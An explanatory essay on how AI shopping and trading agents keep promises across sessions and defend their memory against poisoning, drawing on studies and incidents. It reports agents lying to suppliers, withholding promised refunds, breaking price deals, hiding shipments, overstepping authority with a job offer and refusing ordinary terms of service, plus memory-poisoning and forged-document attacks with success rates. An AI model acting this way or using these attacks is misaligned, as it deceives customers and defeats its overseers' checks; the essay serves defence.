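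Counterparty records also help the agent reward good conduct. A seller can escape a bad record by opening a new account, but it then loses any good reputation it has built. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) model this choice in *Tempting the Agent*. Roughly, a seller stays honest if it would gain less by cheating than it would lose in future business, the cost of starting again and any forfeited deposit. A better reputation brings more business, but it also lets the seller take more by cheating. A deposit is less useful against a money pump, because the agent agreed to every trade and it may be hard to show that anyone broke a rule.

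Good records have to be hard to fake. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) rates sellers by the chains of past payments that connect them to a buyer's trusted network. The paper uses data from 66 million agent transactions worth $6.1 million and simulates attacks on the ratings seen by 813 buyers. Manipulating the ratings cost the equivalent of 20% of those buyers' total spending and was about 23 times harder than with a standard method based on similarities between buyers. An exploiter who expects to take more than that may still find the manipulation worthwhile.

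Records can reveal that several accounts belong together. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, studied ERC-8004, an open system for registering and rating AI agents, on three blockchains. They traced where each reviewer's account got its first money and looked for reviewers whose funding led back to a common source. They flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. Without the flagged reviews, 86.8% of rated agents on Base had no valid feedback left. The system stops owners from rating their own agents, but they can get round this by paying for another account.

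A common source of funds is only a clue, since customers of one currency exchange may all receive money from the same account. But in the largest groups, the reviewers also reused the same scores and labels across many agents, which looks more like automation than independent opinion. Xiong and colleagues recommend limiting the influence of each person or organisation behind the accounts, rather than of each account. A shopping agent could look for such clues in its log, such as three new accounts that share a payment address and offer the three parts of one cycle within a few days. It could then apply a single limit to all three accounts.

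### When nobody is to blame

An agent can lose money this way even when no one is trying to exploit it. Suppose the agent holds laptop A. Ann has laptop C and would rather have A, so they swap. Ben has laptop B and would rather have C, so he and the agent swap. Carla has another laptop of the same model and condition as A, and offers to trade it for B plus $10. If the agent accepts, it ends up with the same kind of laptop it started with and $10 less. Ann, Ben and Carla don't know each other, all were honest, and each got a laptop they preferred.

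Ann, Ben and Carla could have exchanged laptops without the agent. Carla's would go to Ann, Ann's to Ben, and Ben's to Carla. The agent acted as their broker and paid $10 to do so.

The agent's log of these trades could look just like the log of a pump run through three accounts. Verifying identities won't prevent the loss, because everyone is who they claim to be. Reporting Carla as an exploiter would be unfair, and she could lose honest business if she were put on a shared blacklist.

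The cycle check still flags her offer. If the agent refuses, it saves $10 but keeps B, which it likes less than A. It would do better to offer to swap B for Carla's A without any payment. She prefers B, so she may well agree, and the agent would then have A again. The agent can safely make the same counter-offer to an exploiter, so it doesn't have to work out whether it is dealing with one.

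## Keeping promises from one session to the next

An agent can plan to keep A or promise someone that it will. Either way, it has to refuse the same offers. The agent can drop its own plan, which is why philosophers argue about resolute choice, but a promise gives another party a claim on the agent, and normally only that party can release the agent from it.

A plan protects the agent from its own later choices. If the agent refuses a discount today and sticks to the refusal, a customer gains nothing by asking again tomorrow. An agent that makes a new decision in every session will probably give in eventually.

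A kept promise protects whoever relies on it, so others can offer the agent deals that pay off only later. Suppose a shop will take $30 off a printer if the agent promises to buy three ink refills over the next year, and the shop makes $15 on each refill. If the agent keeps its promise with probability p and otherwise buys its ink elsewhere, the discount earns the shop on average

45p − 30

dollars. It is worth offering only if p is above two thirds. An agent known to forget its promises overnight will have to pay full price.

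A designer can also turn a refusal into a promise by having the agent promise its user not to give discounts without asking. A customer may still persuade the agent that a discount is a good idea, but only the user can release the agent from its promise.

### The shop that went back to discounts

The best-documented case of an agent failing to stick to a refusal comes from a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop for about a month in 2025, with help from Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves and, without telling Claudius, acted as its wholesaler. The shop's full history was too long for the model's context, so Claudius had tools for saving notes.

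The shop lost money, most steeply when Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes and priced them below cost. Customers talked it into handing out discount codes, and others then used those codes to lower their own quoted prices. It also gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it offered Anthropic staff 25% off when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point. After more discussion, it announced that it would simplify its prices and eliminate discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

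Anthropic suspects that training as a helpful assistant made the model far too willing to agree to requests, and it also calls learning and memory substantial challenges. It doesn't say whether Claudius saved its decision in its notes. A better record might have helped if Claudius forgot the decision, but if it remembered and gave in anyway, it needed a firmer constraint, such as a checkout system that rejected discount codes.

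Claudius's notes weren't always reliable either. It once claimed to have visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address, to sign a contract with Andon Labs. Later, its notes described a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never happened. An agent can therefore record a promise that nobody made, even if no attacker planted it.

### A manager and a checklist

For the second phase, Anthropic switched Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. According to Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025), Claudius now had a database of customers, suppliers and orders, a tool for setting reminders, and a way to collect payment before ordering. It could always see what it had paid for its stock. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared.

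Claudius also got a manager, an AI agent called Seymour Cash, whose approval it needed for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. It also approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic notes that Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots.

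A fixed procedure worked better. Before quoting for a new product, Claudius had to check the price and delivery time with its research tools. The checks made its quotes higher and its delivery dates later, but both were more realistic. Anthropic compares such checklists to an institutional memory, since they stop staff from repeating mistakes. It also credits better prompts and says that customers had begun to tire of asking for deals. It is therefore hard to tell how much each change contributed.

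The improved shop was still easy to manipulate. Anthropic let *Wall Street Journal* reporters test both versions, and according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), they bankrupted the vending machine by persuading the agent to give away its entire stock.

### Promises that agents remember and break

In later experiments, agents have often broken promises they remembered. Most of the evidence comes from Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, in which a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. In a version called Arena, several models run machines at the same location.

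Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported that during one Arena test, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. The models agreed to charge at least $2.15 a bottle, and Sol immediately dropped to $2.14, according to Sizov's (2026) Ukrainian article on Claude Opus 5's "ruthless" vending. When Claude Opus 5 matched that price, Sol complained to the simulated management and demanded a penalty. Sol evidently remembered the agreement well enough to hold a rival to it, though nobody should want agents to keep a price-fixing agreement.

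Some models also withheld refunds from customers. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 agreed to refund a customer for an expired Snickers bar and then kept the money, reasoning that every dollar mattered. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 paid only $8.54 in refunds over six Arena runs. In one run, it reasoned that ignoring refund emails carried no clear penalty. GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 in refunds and still won.

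The September results in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) are similar. GPT-6 Sol sold stock it had promised to withdraw, and Claude Opus 5.5 misled suppliers about the terms they had agreed. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in its context or its reasoning shows that it made the number up, so these lies weren't memory lapses. Grok 4.7 wrote into its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments, so persistent memory can preserve a dishonest policy as well as a promise.

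A simulation that rewards only the final balance encourages this kind of behaviour, and real customers can complain or go elsewhere. Breaking promises also doesn't seem necessary for a high score. GPT-6 Astra, which Andon Labs says never lied, had the highest average balance, at $15,515.

Agents can also make promises for people to keep. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which Claude agents traded the belongings of 69 employees. The agents struck 186 deals, worth just over $4,000, without asking anyone to approve them. One agent bought an employee the same snowboard he already owned. The employees then met and exchanged the goods, and one honoured her agent's offer of a free day with her dog.

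### Holding on to an unspoken decision

Two parties know about a promise, so an agent that forgets it can ask the other one. But many plans have to stay private. For example, a buyer who learns the lowest price an agent will accept will offer only that. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Parviz and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can stick to a decision they haven't stated.

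In Hangman, the host thinks of a word and the player guesses its letters. A model may choose a word while reasoning about its first reply, but standard chat interfaces discard that reasoning before the next turn. Suppose the board shows _ a _ e and the player guesses g. The correct answer is yes if the host chose "game" and no if it chose "lane". But the conversation so far is identical in both cases, so a model that sees only the conversation has the same chance of saying yes in each, and can't be sure of answering correctly in both. The proof doesn't apply to a program that always uses "game", which could answer consistently without any memory. Similarly, an agent doesn't have to remember a minimum price if the designer has fixed it in the code.

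The researchers let each game run for four turns and then copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch, they asked the model for its secret. In each of the others, they asked whether the secret was a particular word, either the one revealed in the first branch or another that fitted the clues. To pass, the model had to confirm its own word and reject the rest, without having given the word away earlier. They also used a medical game in which the model played a patient with a hidden illness. They tested four open-weight models, with 50 runs for each combination of game, model and type of memory. The table gives the lowest and highest pass rates among the four models.

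| What the model could consult | Hangman | Medical game |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| One of four systems that retrieve memories | 0–14% | 0–50% |
| All its earlier reasoning | 82–98% | 16–82% |
| A private note, rewritten when the model chose to | 12–78% | 14–50% |
| A private note, rewritten every turn | 76–100% | 18–96% |

The retrieval systems failed because they store what appears in the conversation, and the secret never appeared there. The private note was a short text that the program loaded in full at every turn. It worked best when the program made the model update it after each reply. The note usually took up fewer than 100 tokens (words or parts of words), about a tenth of the space needed to keep all the earlier reasoning. Qwen3-32B, which tended to reveal its illness, had the weakest results in the medical game.

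These were short games within a single conversation, so they are only indirect evidence about promises kept for weeks. Still, they suggest keeping an agent's private limits in a note it always sees rather than in a store it has to search. Baldelli and colleagues warn that a private note also gives an agent a place to hide information from its user. A shopping agent's note should be hidden from sellers, but the user should be able to read it.

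### The commitment record

Suppose an agent is selling its user's bicycle. Nadia agrees to pay $200 and pays a $20 deposit, but she can't collect it until Friday. The agent promises to hold it for her and makes this entry:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Parties | The user, represented by the agent, and Nadia |
| Terms | Hold the bicycle for Nadia and sell it to her for $200, including the $20 deposit |
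| Conditions | Nadia collects it in person and pays the other $180 |
| Expiry | Friday, 6 p.m. |
| Who authorised it | The user, who allowed the agent to hold the bicycle for up to a week |
| What releases the agent | Nadia's written agreement, or loss of the bicycle; either way, she gets her deposit back |
| Status and evidence | Open; Nadia's confirmation and the deposit receipt |

The user would actually accept $150. That figure belongs in the private note, because Nadia should have a copy of the commitment record.

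The authorisation field needs particular care. Claudius had no authority to hire anyone, but when someone told it about thefts from its fridge, it offered that person a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that a delegated task should come with clear limits on the agent's authority, and that actions that are hard to undo, such as sending an external email, need stricter controls. They also want agents to ask a person when a request is technically allowed but unclear in context.

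An agent can also lose sales by being too cautious. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes an Andon Labs test in which GPT-6.2 Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service. Its businesses lost an average of $89 each, less than the other two models' businesses, but sold nothing.

A reasonable procedure for making and keeping a promise would be:

1. Check that the user has authorised this kind of promise and that it doesn't conflict with an existing one.
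2. Save the entry as "proposed" before sending anything. If the session crashes after sending an unsaved promise, the other party will expect the agent to keep a promise it knows nothing about.
3. Send the terms. When the other party accepts them, save the confirmation and change the status to "open".
4. Load every open commitment at the start of each session.
5. Use ordinary code to check each proposed action against them, and block any action that would break one.
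6. When the matter ends, mark the entry as kept, expired, released or broken, but don't delete it.

### One promise in three sessions

On Monday, the agent makes the promise to Nadia, saves the entry and receives her confirmation.

On Wednesday, a new session starts and Omar offers $230 for the bicycle. Without the record, the agent would see a bicycle for sale and an offer above the asking price, and would probably accept. With the record, the agent tells Omar that the bicycle is on hold until Friday evening and offers to contact him if it becomes available. The agent can also ask Nadia whether she would give up the bicycle for $15 and her deposit back, which would leave the user $15 better off. She says no, so the agent keeps the bicycle on hold for her.

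On Friday, Nadia arrives at five, pays $180 and takes the bicycle, and the agent marks the promise as kept in its third session. If she hadn't come, the hold would have expired at six and the agent could have sold it to Omar.

The user gets $30 less than Omar would have paid. But Nadia might not have paid a deposit or made the trip without a reliable promise, and on Monday she was the only buyer. If the agent had only planned to sell to Nadia, it would have been right to change the plan, because it would have planned differently on Monday had it known about Omar's offer. A promise has to remain binding despite some news of this kind, or it wouldn't protect Nadia when she needs it.

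### When a promise goes wrong

If an agent keeps every promise no matter how someone obtained it, a manipulator has to succeed only once. An accurate record of promises then makes the damage worse, since a forgetful agent might have forgotten the bad one. But if the agent can cancel any promise by saying that someone manipulated it, nobody can rely on its promises.

It seems sensible to release an agent from a promise only if the promise relied on a false statement that mattered to its decision and that it can check. During a vote to name Claudius's new manager, one employee claimed without evidence that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular name. Claudius believed this and ended up announcing that an employee called Mihir had become the actual chief executive. An agent shouldn't have to honour anything it promised because of such a claim. But a customer who merely pleads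 for a discount hasn't deceived anyone, so the agent should honour the price it quoted, though it needn't offer that price again.

For larger promises, the agent can say in advance that they won't be final until the user or a new session confirms them. A new session can judge the terms without having been exposed to the persuasion that led to them.

If an agent learns that it should never have made a promise, it should explain the problem and return any money it has received. For example, Claudius and Cash were ready to lock in a price of $0.65 a pound for 400 pounds of onions in January, but Cash cancelled the deal after another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures.

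A valid promise can also become impossible to keep. If someone steals the bicycle on Thursday, the agent can't deliver it, and the release clause covers what happens to the deposit. If the user simply decides to keep the bicycle, the promise still holds, so the agent should ask Nadia to release it from the promise and perhaps offer her something for her trouble.

Two simultaneous sessions may promise the bicycle to Nadia and Omar if each checks the record before the other saves its entry. Both sessions should use one shared database that accepts only one active hold per item, counting proposed holds as active. The slower session then can't save its entry, so it never sends its promise. The same method works for a shared budget, as long as each session reserves the money it promises to pay. If two conflicting promises have already gone out, the agent should quickly tell everyone involved and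 ask the user how to compensate whoever loses out.

### Who can release the agent

Without an expiry date, the agent would hold the bicycle forever if Nadia changed her mind and didn't tell anyone. Expiry also limits the cost of a bad promise. If a customer talks a shopkeeping agent into 25% off all orders, a discount code that lasts a week will usually cost far less than one that never expires. Expiry also keeps old commitments from gradually filling the agent's context, since the agent loads every open commitment at the start of a session.

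Refusals are different, because an exploiter who knows when a refusal expires can wait until then. It is safer to have the user review a refusal every few months and to keep it in force until they decide whether to lift it.

Making it easy for an agent to release itself from a commitment is risky because an exploiter will ask it to. Claudius could resume discounts whenever a customer gave it a good enough reason, so its decision to stop gave the shop little protection. If an agent has a 5% chance of releasing itself each time someone asks, it has a 92% chance of doing so within 50 requests, even if it remembers its refusal perfectly.

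A good rule is to require consent from whoever would be worse off if the promise were dropped. Nadia can release the agent from holding the bicycle, and the user can release it from a promise not to give discounts, but a customer who wants a discount can't. Seymour Cash's record suggests that a second copy of the same model shouldn't have this power either, since it is likely to give in to the same arguments.

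Strict release rules can make an honest mistake expensive. Suppose the agent types $20 instead of $200, and Nadia accepts at once. She has little reason to release the agent from the promise, and no clause in the record covers typing errors. The user should be able to overrule the record in such a case, but the agent should then tell Nadia and mark the promise as broken rather than released. Otherwise, its record will make it look more reliable than it is.

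## Forged records and poisoned memory

An agent that keeps its recorded promises will also keep forged ones. Suppose an attacker forges an entry in the commitment record stating that Victor has already paid $200 for the bicycle and will collect it tonight. Victor has paid nothing. An agent that did not treat its records as binding might ask for the money or sell to Omar, but an agent that honours them gives Victor the bicycle. The more faithfully an agent follows its records, the more an attacker can gain from memory poisoning.

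### How sure the agent has to be

Let p be the chance that a recorded agreement is genuine. Compared with ignoring the record, honouring a genuine agreement is worth V to the user, and honouring a forged one costs L. On average, honouring the record gains

pV − (1 − p)L

so the agent should honour it only if

p > L/(V + L)

If keeping a genuine promise is worth $20 in goodwill and keeping a forged one costs the user a $200 bicycle, the agent should keep a promise only if the probability that it is genuine is above 200/220, or about 91%.

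The agent can often check a record before acting on it. If a check costs c and always exposes a forgery, checking gains pV − c on average. Checking is better than honouring the record unchecked when 1 − p is above c/L, and better than ignoring it when p is above c/V. If a check costs $1 of the user's time, the agent should check whenever p is between 5% and 99.5%, so it should ask before handing over the bicycle even if it is 99% sure the record is genuine.

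The threshold is lower for entries that can do less harm. Suppose someone falsely records in the list of rejected options that the agent turned down the morning flight with a $500 voucher. The agent will then refuse the same flight with any smaller voucher, so the user may miss a good deal but doesn't pay anything. Deleting an entry can be worse, because if the plain morning flight disappears from the list, the agent may pay $15 to get back a flight it once had for free.

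The value of p also depends on how the agent behaves. Perhaps 99% of its records are genuine only because nobody has found it worthwhile to forge them. If the agent starts honouring every record without checking it, attackers have a reason to forge some.

### How false entries get in

| Route | What the attacker has to do |
|---|---|
| Conversation | Tell the agent something that it saves as a fact or a preference |
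| Web pages, emails and documents | Get the agent to read a false claim during an ordinary task |
| Summaries | Repeat a claim until it looks important enough to keep |
| Shared stores | Control another agent or account that writes to the same memory |
| Compromised tools | Control a tool whose results the agent saves |
| Direct editing | Get write access to the files or database |

An attacker needs write access to edit the memory directly, and anyone who controls one user of a shared store has that access. In the other attacks, the agent usually writes the false entry itself.

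*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) groups attacks by how much access they require. AgentPoison (2024), an early attack, needed write access to the agent's stored material. It worked at least 80% of the time, although the poisoned entries made up less than 0.1% of the store. MINJA (2025) showed that an attacker without write access could plant harmful records by asking the agent questions that led it to create and store them.

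An agent can also record false permissions without being attacked. In an experiment from *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026), researchers fed an agent's own action logs back into its history for three rounds. The model that wrote the agent's memory created 171 permission records supported only by those logs, compared with 4 when the added text was neutral. In nearly all the failures that came from the logs, it had recorded an order, a refusal or a referral as a grant of permission. Unauthorised actions rose by less than three percentage points, but legitimate actions fell by 14 points.

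### Attacks through what the agent reads

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) introduces MPBench, a set of 3,240 test cases in which false content reaches an agent through web pages, emails, files and similar sources. The attacker has no write access and can't pose as the user. The researchers tested two agent programs, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running the model GPT-OSS-120B. They inspected the agent's memory after each task, then asked a related question in a new session to see whether the false entry affected its behaviour.

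On average, about 50% of the attacks got a false entry into memory (34% on OpenClaw and 67% on HERMES). Once stored, the entries affected behaviour 17% of the time on OpenClaw and 65% on HERMES. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES.

Dash and colleagues attribute the difference to how freely each program uses its memory. HERMES saves more and loads its saved memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the agent calls a search tool. An agent that wants to keep its promises should load every open commitment at the start of a session, but it would then load any forged commitments too, so it is especially important to control what enters the record of commitments.

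In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) test an attack they call GhostWriter, which also needs no write access and sends the agent false information by email and calendar invitation. For example, an email gives a false new address for a colleague, and the agent later sends the user's message there. They tried 16 scenarios, five times each, on five memory systems with four models. The agents saved the false information about 98% of the time and acted on it about 60% of the time. The least vulnerable system stores past attempts at tasks as examples, which its agent is less likely to treat as facts.

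*InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which a single message can make an agent give a chosen answer when someone later asks about a particular topic. The attacker can't read or edit the agent's memory, but talks to the agent once or sends the message through a compromised tool. With a small open model, the agent retrieved the poisoned entry for 46.5% of later questions on the topic. When it did, it gave the attacker's answer 76.6% of the time, for an overall success rate of 35.6%. Repairing the compromised tool doesn't help once the entry is in memory. However, the attacker has to tune the message on the agent's model or a closely related one. A version tuned on two model families failed completely on a third.

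*Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) measured whether agents save a false instruction and, as a separate step, whether they act on it. The attacker cannot write to the agent's memory but can place documents where the agent looks things up. In the first session, the user asks the agent to find and save the organisation's rules, and the agent finds a false rule to copy outgoing email to an outside address. After two unrelated sessions, the user asks for a draft status email. Of 29 hosted models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, seven sent the email to the attacker in at least 90% of runs, and another eleven did so in some runs.

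GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 never emailed the attacker in 40 runs each, although they usually had the attacker's address in memory. But the user had asked only for a draft, and these models rarely sent any email. When the user supplied the content and asked them to send it, they sent it to the attacker in 20, 5 and 6 of 20 runs respectively. So a false entry that has done no harm for weeks may still be dangerous. An attacker's address in memory can also be a good sign. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, every record that contained it was a security warning.

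*After the Attacker Leaves* (2026) gives the most worrying example for a shopping agent. A monitor's product page ends with a fake customer question and answer about a change in the shop's payment address. The attacker only needs to get this text onto the page. An agent running Qwen3-235B saved the false address for future orders, and the attack succeeded. The agent also got full marks for the user's task, so a user who checked only whether the task was done would not have noticed the attack.

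### Attacks on the records themselves

*Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) describes FARMA, an attack that forges an agent's records of its own reasoning. The attacker needs write access to the agent's memory, perhaps through a compromised plugin or a shared store. The attacker adds three entries stating that the agent has already carried out some check, then ten more that cite the earlier ones as precedent. The agent then treats the check as done and skips it.

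In 50 trials per condition, FARMA made a medical-records agent skip validation every time with each of three models. A shopping agent skipped its product comparison and made the attacker's choice 48% of the time. Karamchandani and colleagues suggest that the shopping agent did better because it could see three product listings when it decided. The models, such as GPT-4o-mini, are old by now, but an exploiter with write access could use the same method in a money pump, by adding false records that the agent had already checked a swap for cycles.

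Forged precedents also defeat defences that look for unusual entries. A-MemGuard, for example, compares new entries with the rest of the memory, but after enough forgeries the genuine entries are the unusual ones. A-MemGuard reduced FARMA's success rate against the shopping agent only from 48% to 38%.

Researchers have attacked money-handling agents by editing their records. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (2025) describes an attack on an agent that transfers cryptocurrency. The attacker had access to the agent's memory database and added an instruction to change the recipient of future transfers. When the user then requested a transfer to someone else, the agent sent the money to the attacker. The experiment used a test network, so nobody lost real money.

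In *TradeTrap* (2025), the attacker can write to the files where trading agents record their holdings. After each real session, the attacker adds invented trades that sell the agent's shares and buy others. The agents' performance fell substantially. They traded too little and allocated their money poorly rather than making wild bets, so an owner could easily mistake their behavior for a cautious strategy. Comparing the files with a broker's statement would expose the forgery.

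### The forged board vote

An attacker can also show an agent a forged document. The best-known case comes from the *Wall Street Journal*'s own trial of Claudius, the shopkeeping agent from Project Vend. The newspaper published the story on 18 December 2025, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1313*, and the full story also appeared in To Vima.

One reporter had already got the first version of Claudius to stop charging by citing an invented company rule, and the shop was soon more than $1,000 in the red. In the second version, the shop's manager, Seymour Cash, stopped the free offers. Investigations reporter Katherine Long responded with a PDF that described the shop as a public-benefit corporation whose mission included fun for the newspaper's staff. She also forged board minutes, according to which the board had suspended all for-profit sales and Cash's authority to approve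 decisions. Claudius passed this on to Cash, who accepted it after some discussion, and everything was free again.

Long had no write access to either agent's memory and didn't need it. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius may have lost track of its goals because its context had filled up. That may be part of the explanation, but neither agent had a reliable way to find out whether the board existed. The minutes listed people in the shop's own Slack channel as board members, so asking them might only have led more people to join the hoax. Claudius should have asked Andon Labs, using contact details it had before the dispute began.

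### What filters catch

Many defences look for suspicious text before the agent saves or uses it. The best off-the-shelf filter that Dash and colleagues tested, PromptArmor, caught 84% of attacks that contained explicit commands or similar signs, but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary facts. It wrongly flagged 1% of harmless text.

Suppose 80% of the agreements that reach an agent are genuine. If every forgery contained an open command, an agreement that passed the filter would be genuine with probability

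(0.80 × 0.99) / (0.80 × 0.99 + 0.20 × 0.16) ≈ 96%

which is above the 91% threshold. If the forgeries looked like ordinary facts, the filter would miss 57.5% of them, and the probability would be only 87%. The agent should then refuse to honour the agreement without a further check. GhostWriter's politely worded messages were even harder to catch. When Torres and colleagues ran PromptArmor on them, it detected 6%.

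Other defences limit what the agent may save or do. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) tracks which earlier memory entries influenced each new one. The table gives the measured effect of several defences.

| Defence | Test | Attacks that succeed without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rules for saving, plus a screen at retrieval (Torres and colleagues) | False emails and invitations | About 60% | Below 12% with three models, 20% with a fourth |
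| Check for signs of forged reasoning (Karamchandani and colleagues) | Shopping agent | 48% | 0% |
| Security rules in the prompt (Leong) | Nine open-weight models | 88.6% | 77.8% |
| Removing the agent's recall tool (Leong) | The same nine models | 88.6% | 11.1% |
| Signatures alone (Ouyang and Hou) | Six banking tasks | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Tracking the sources of each entry (Ouyang and Hou) | The same six tasks | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

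Some of these results look better than they are. The attackers who faced the strict saving rules didn't know about them. SENTINEL, the check for forged reasoning, gave no significant protection against an attacker who knew its patterns and reworded the forgeries. It wrongly rejected none of 326 harmless records in its own tests, but *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) reports that SENTINEL blocked a third of legitimate cases in a later test, because genuine audit logs use the same official-sounding words as forgeries.

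The improvement from security rules in the prompt came from a single model, and Leong couldn't reproduce that model's result. Removing the recall tool worked for eight of the nine models. But in a further test on other models, three bypassed this defence by rereading the original document, and one of these sent the email to the attacker in 39 of 40 runs. Removing the tool also makes little sense for an agent whose safety depends on remembering its trades.

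### Where each entry came from

FARMA shows why an agent can't rely on a record's source label. The attacker labelled the forgeries as the agent's own work and marked them as verified, so a defence that trusted those labels let them through. Code outside the model should label each entry's source when it arrives, and rewording the entry later should not raise its trust level.

A signature proves that the holder of a particular key approved an entry and that nobody has changed it since. It would stop an outsider without the key from adding trades to the files in TradeTrap. It wouldn't stop GhostWriter, because the agent itself saves the false address and would sign the entry with its own key. When Ouyang and Hou simulated three attacks, signatures stopped entries from an unknown writer, but not false experiences that arrived by an approved route or false notes that the agent wrote after reading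 planted material.

Tracking sources stopped all three. If a note comes from an untrusted web page, any later summary based on that note is untrusted too. The agent can still read the summary but can't use it to justify a payment. The banking tasks in the table used a live model set up to trust records returned by its tools. With an ordinary set-up, the attacks succeeded in only one of the six tasks, even without a defence.

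The method depends on noticing which old entries influenced a new one. Ouyang and Hou give each link a strength between 0 and 1 and ignore links below a cut-off. In one of their tests, the first link has strength 0.9 and each further link is 30% weaker, so the fifth has strength

0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.22

A cut-off of 0.3 would catch the first link but miss the fifth, and the false claim would then look trustworthy.

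*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) proposes a stricter rule, under which anything derived from an untrusted source stays untrusted unless independent evidence supports it. A shopping agent following this rule would need a lot of independent evidence, since most of what it knows about sellers comes from sellers. Even Nadia's email accepting the terms for the bicycle would count as untrusted. Sometimes the agent can replace a doubtful detail with a trusted one. A version of MemLineage that does this completed five of the six banking tasks under the ordinary set-up, while the versions without source tracking completed two. A shopping agent could similarly take a shop's payment address from the shop's registered details instead of the product page.

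### Logs that nobody can quietly edit

In an append-only log, the agent can add entries but can't change old ones. Each entry can include a short digital fingerprint of the one before it, so if an old entry is changed, it no longer matches the fingerprint in the next entry. The user or a trading partner can keep a copy of the latest fingerprint and later check that the log still matches it.

*Proof-of-Execution Memory* defends against FARMA with a trusted log of this kind. The program that carries out the agent's actions records them, and the agent may skip a check only if that record shows that the check already took place. In tests on nine combinations of model and task, this rule never blocked a skip that a real record supported. The same rule would work for swaps. Only the program that runs the cycle check should be able to record that an offer has passed it. But the log can't prove that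 the check was any good, and it doesn't cover agreements the user made by phone.

*SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026) describes a memory system that lets the agent see records the system can't verify, but not treat them as permission to act. *MutMem* (2026) goes further by checking signatures and versions at every lookup, and the lookup fails if it can't verify the evidence.

A failed lookup can cause harm. An attacker who damages Nadia's entry could make the agent forget that it is holding the bicycle for her, and the agent might then sell it to Omar. If the list of rejected options fails to load, the agent could pay for something it once had for free. The agent therefore shouldn't treat an unreadable record as an empty one. Until the user or a backup supplies the missing information, it can keep what it has and accept only offers that it strictly prefers.

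An attacker can also restore an old copy of the log whose fingerprints are all correct. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) discusses this problem for agents that run on secure hardware. The hardware can prevent the owner of a hacked computer from editing the agent's memory, but whoever operates it can interrupt the agent and return it to an earlier state. In the gap pump, returning the agent to just before the first swap would remove the apple from the list of rejected options. An outside copy of the latest fingerprint would reveal that recent entries were missing, but the agent would still have to recover them. Wiping the memory after an attack likewise erases genuine refusals.

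### Asking someone who would know

A confirmation is useful only if the person who gives it has no reason to lie. Victor has a reason to say he paid for the bicycle even if he didn't. The agent should ask whoever would lose if the record were false, in this case the user, or look for the payment in the user's bank account. If the record includes an airline's promise of a free change back to the morning flight, the agent should ask the airline, because it would bear the cost.

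When the agent asks for confirmation, it also has to reach the right person. After a successful GhostWriter attack, the request may go to the attacker. The agent should therefore take contact details for confirmations from a source that emails and web pages can't change, such as the user's address book.

Several confirmations may be no better than one, because a single attacker can produce them all. FARMA's forged entries all support one another, and an exploiter with ten accounts can confirm the same claim ten times. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* therefore lets supporting evidence raise an entry's trust level only if the evidence is independent and an attacker can't manufacture it with extra identities.

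Attackers can also exploit old confirmations. Suppose the user writes "sell it to Omar" and a minute later writes "wait, don't". Both messages are genuine, but an attacker who hides the second can make the sale look authorised. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) points out that proof of who wrote a message doesn't prevent this. Its method requires the complete, ordered sequence of the user's messages in the session. A simpler safeguard is a single-use code from the user for each important action, which stops an attacker from reusing an old approval.

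Asking the user to confirm every $3 swap works poorly. Under the formula for checks, the agent should ask only when the chance of forgery multiplied by the possible loss exceeds the cost of the user's attention. If that cost is $1 and 2% of records are forged, the agent should ask about losses above $50 and use automatic checks for the rest.

### Keeping agreements apart from notes

An agent's notes are a poor place to keep agreements, even when nobody has tampered with them. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) tested two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, on tentative, second-hand claims about someone's level of access. Both rewrote them as confident facts every time, while a store that kept the original words never did. Agents that later read the notes responded to how confident a claim sounded and paid little attention to its source. A confident false claim could also make them refuse a request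 they should have granted.

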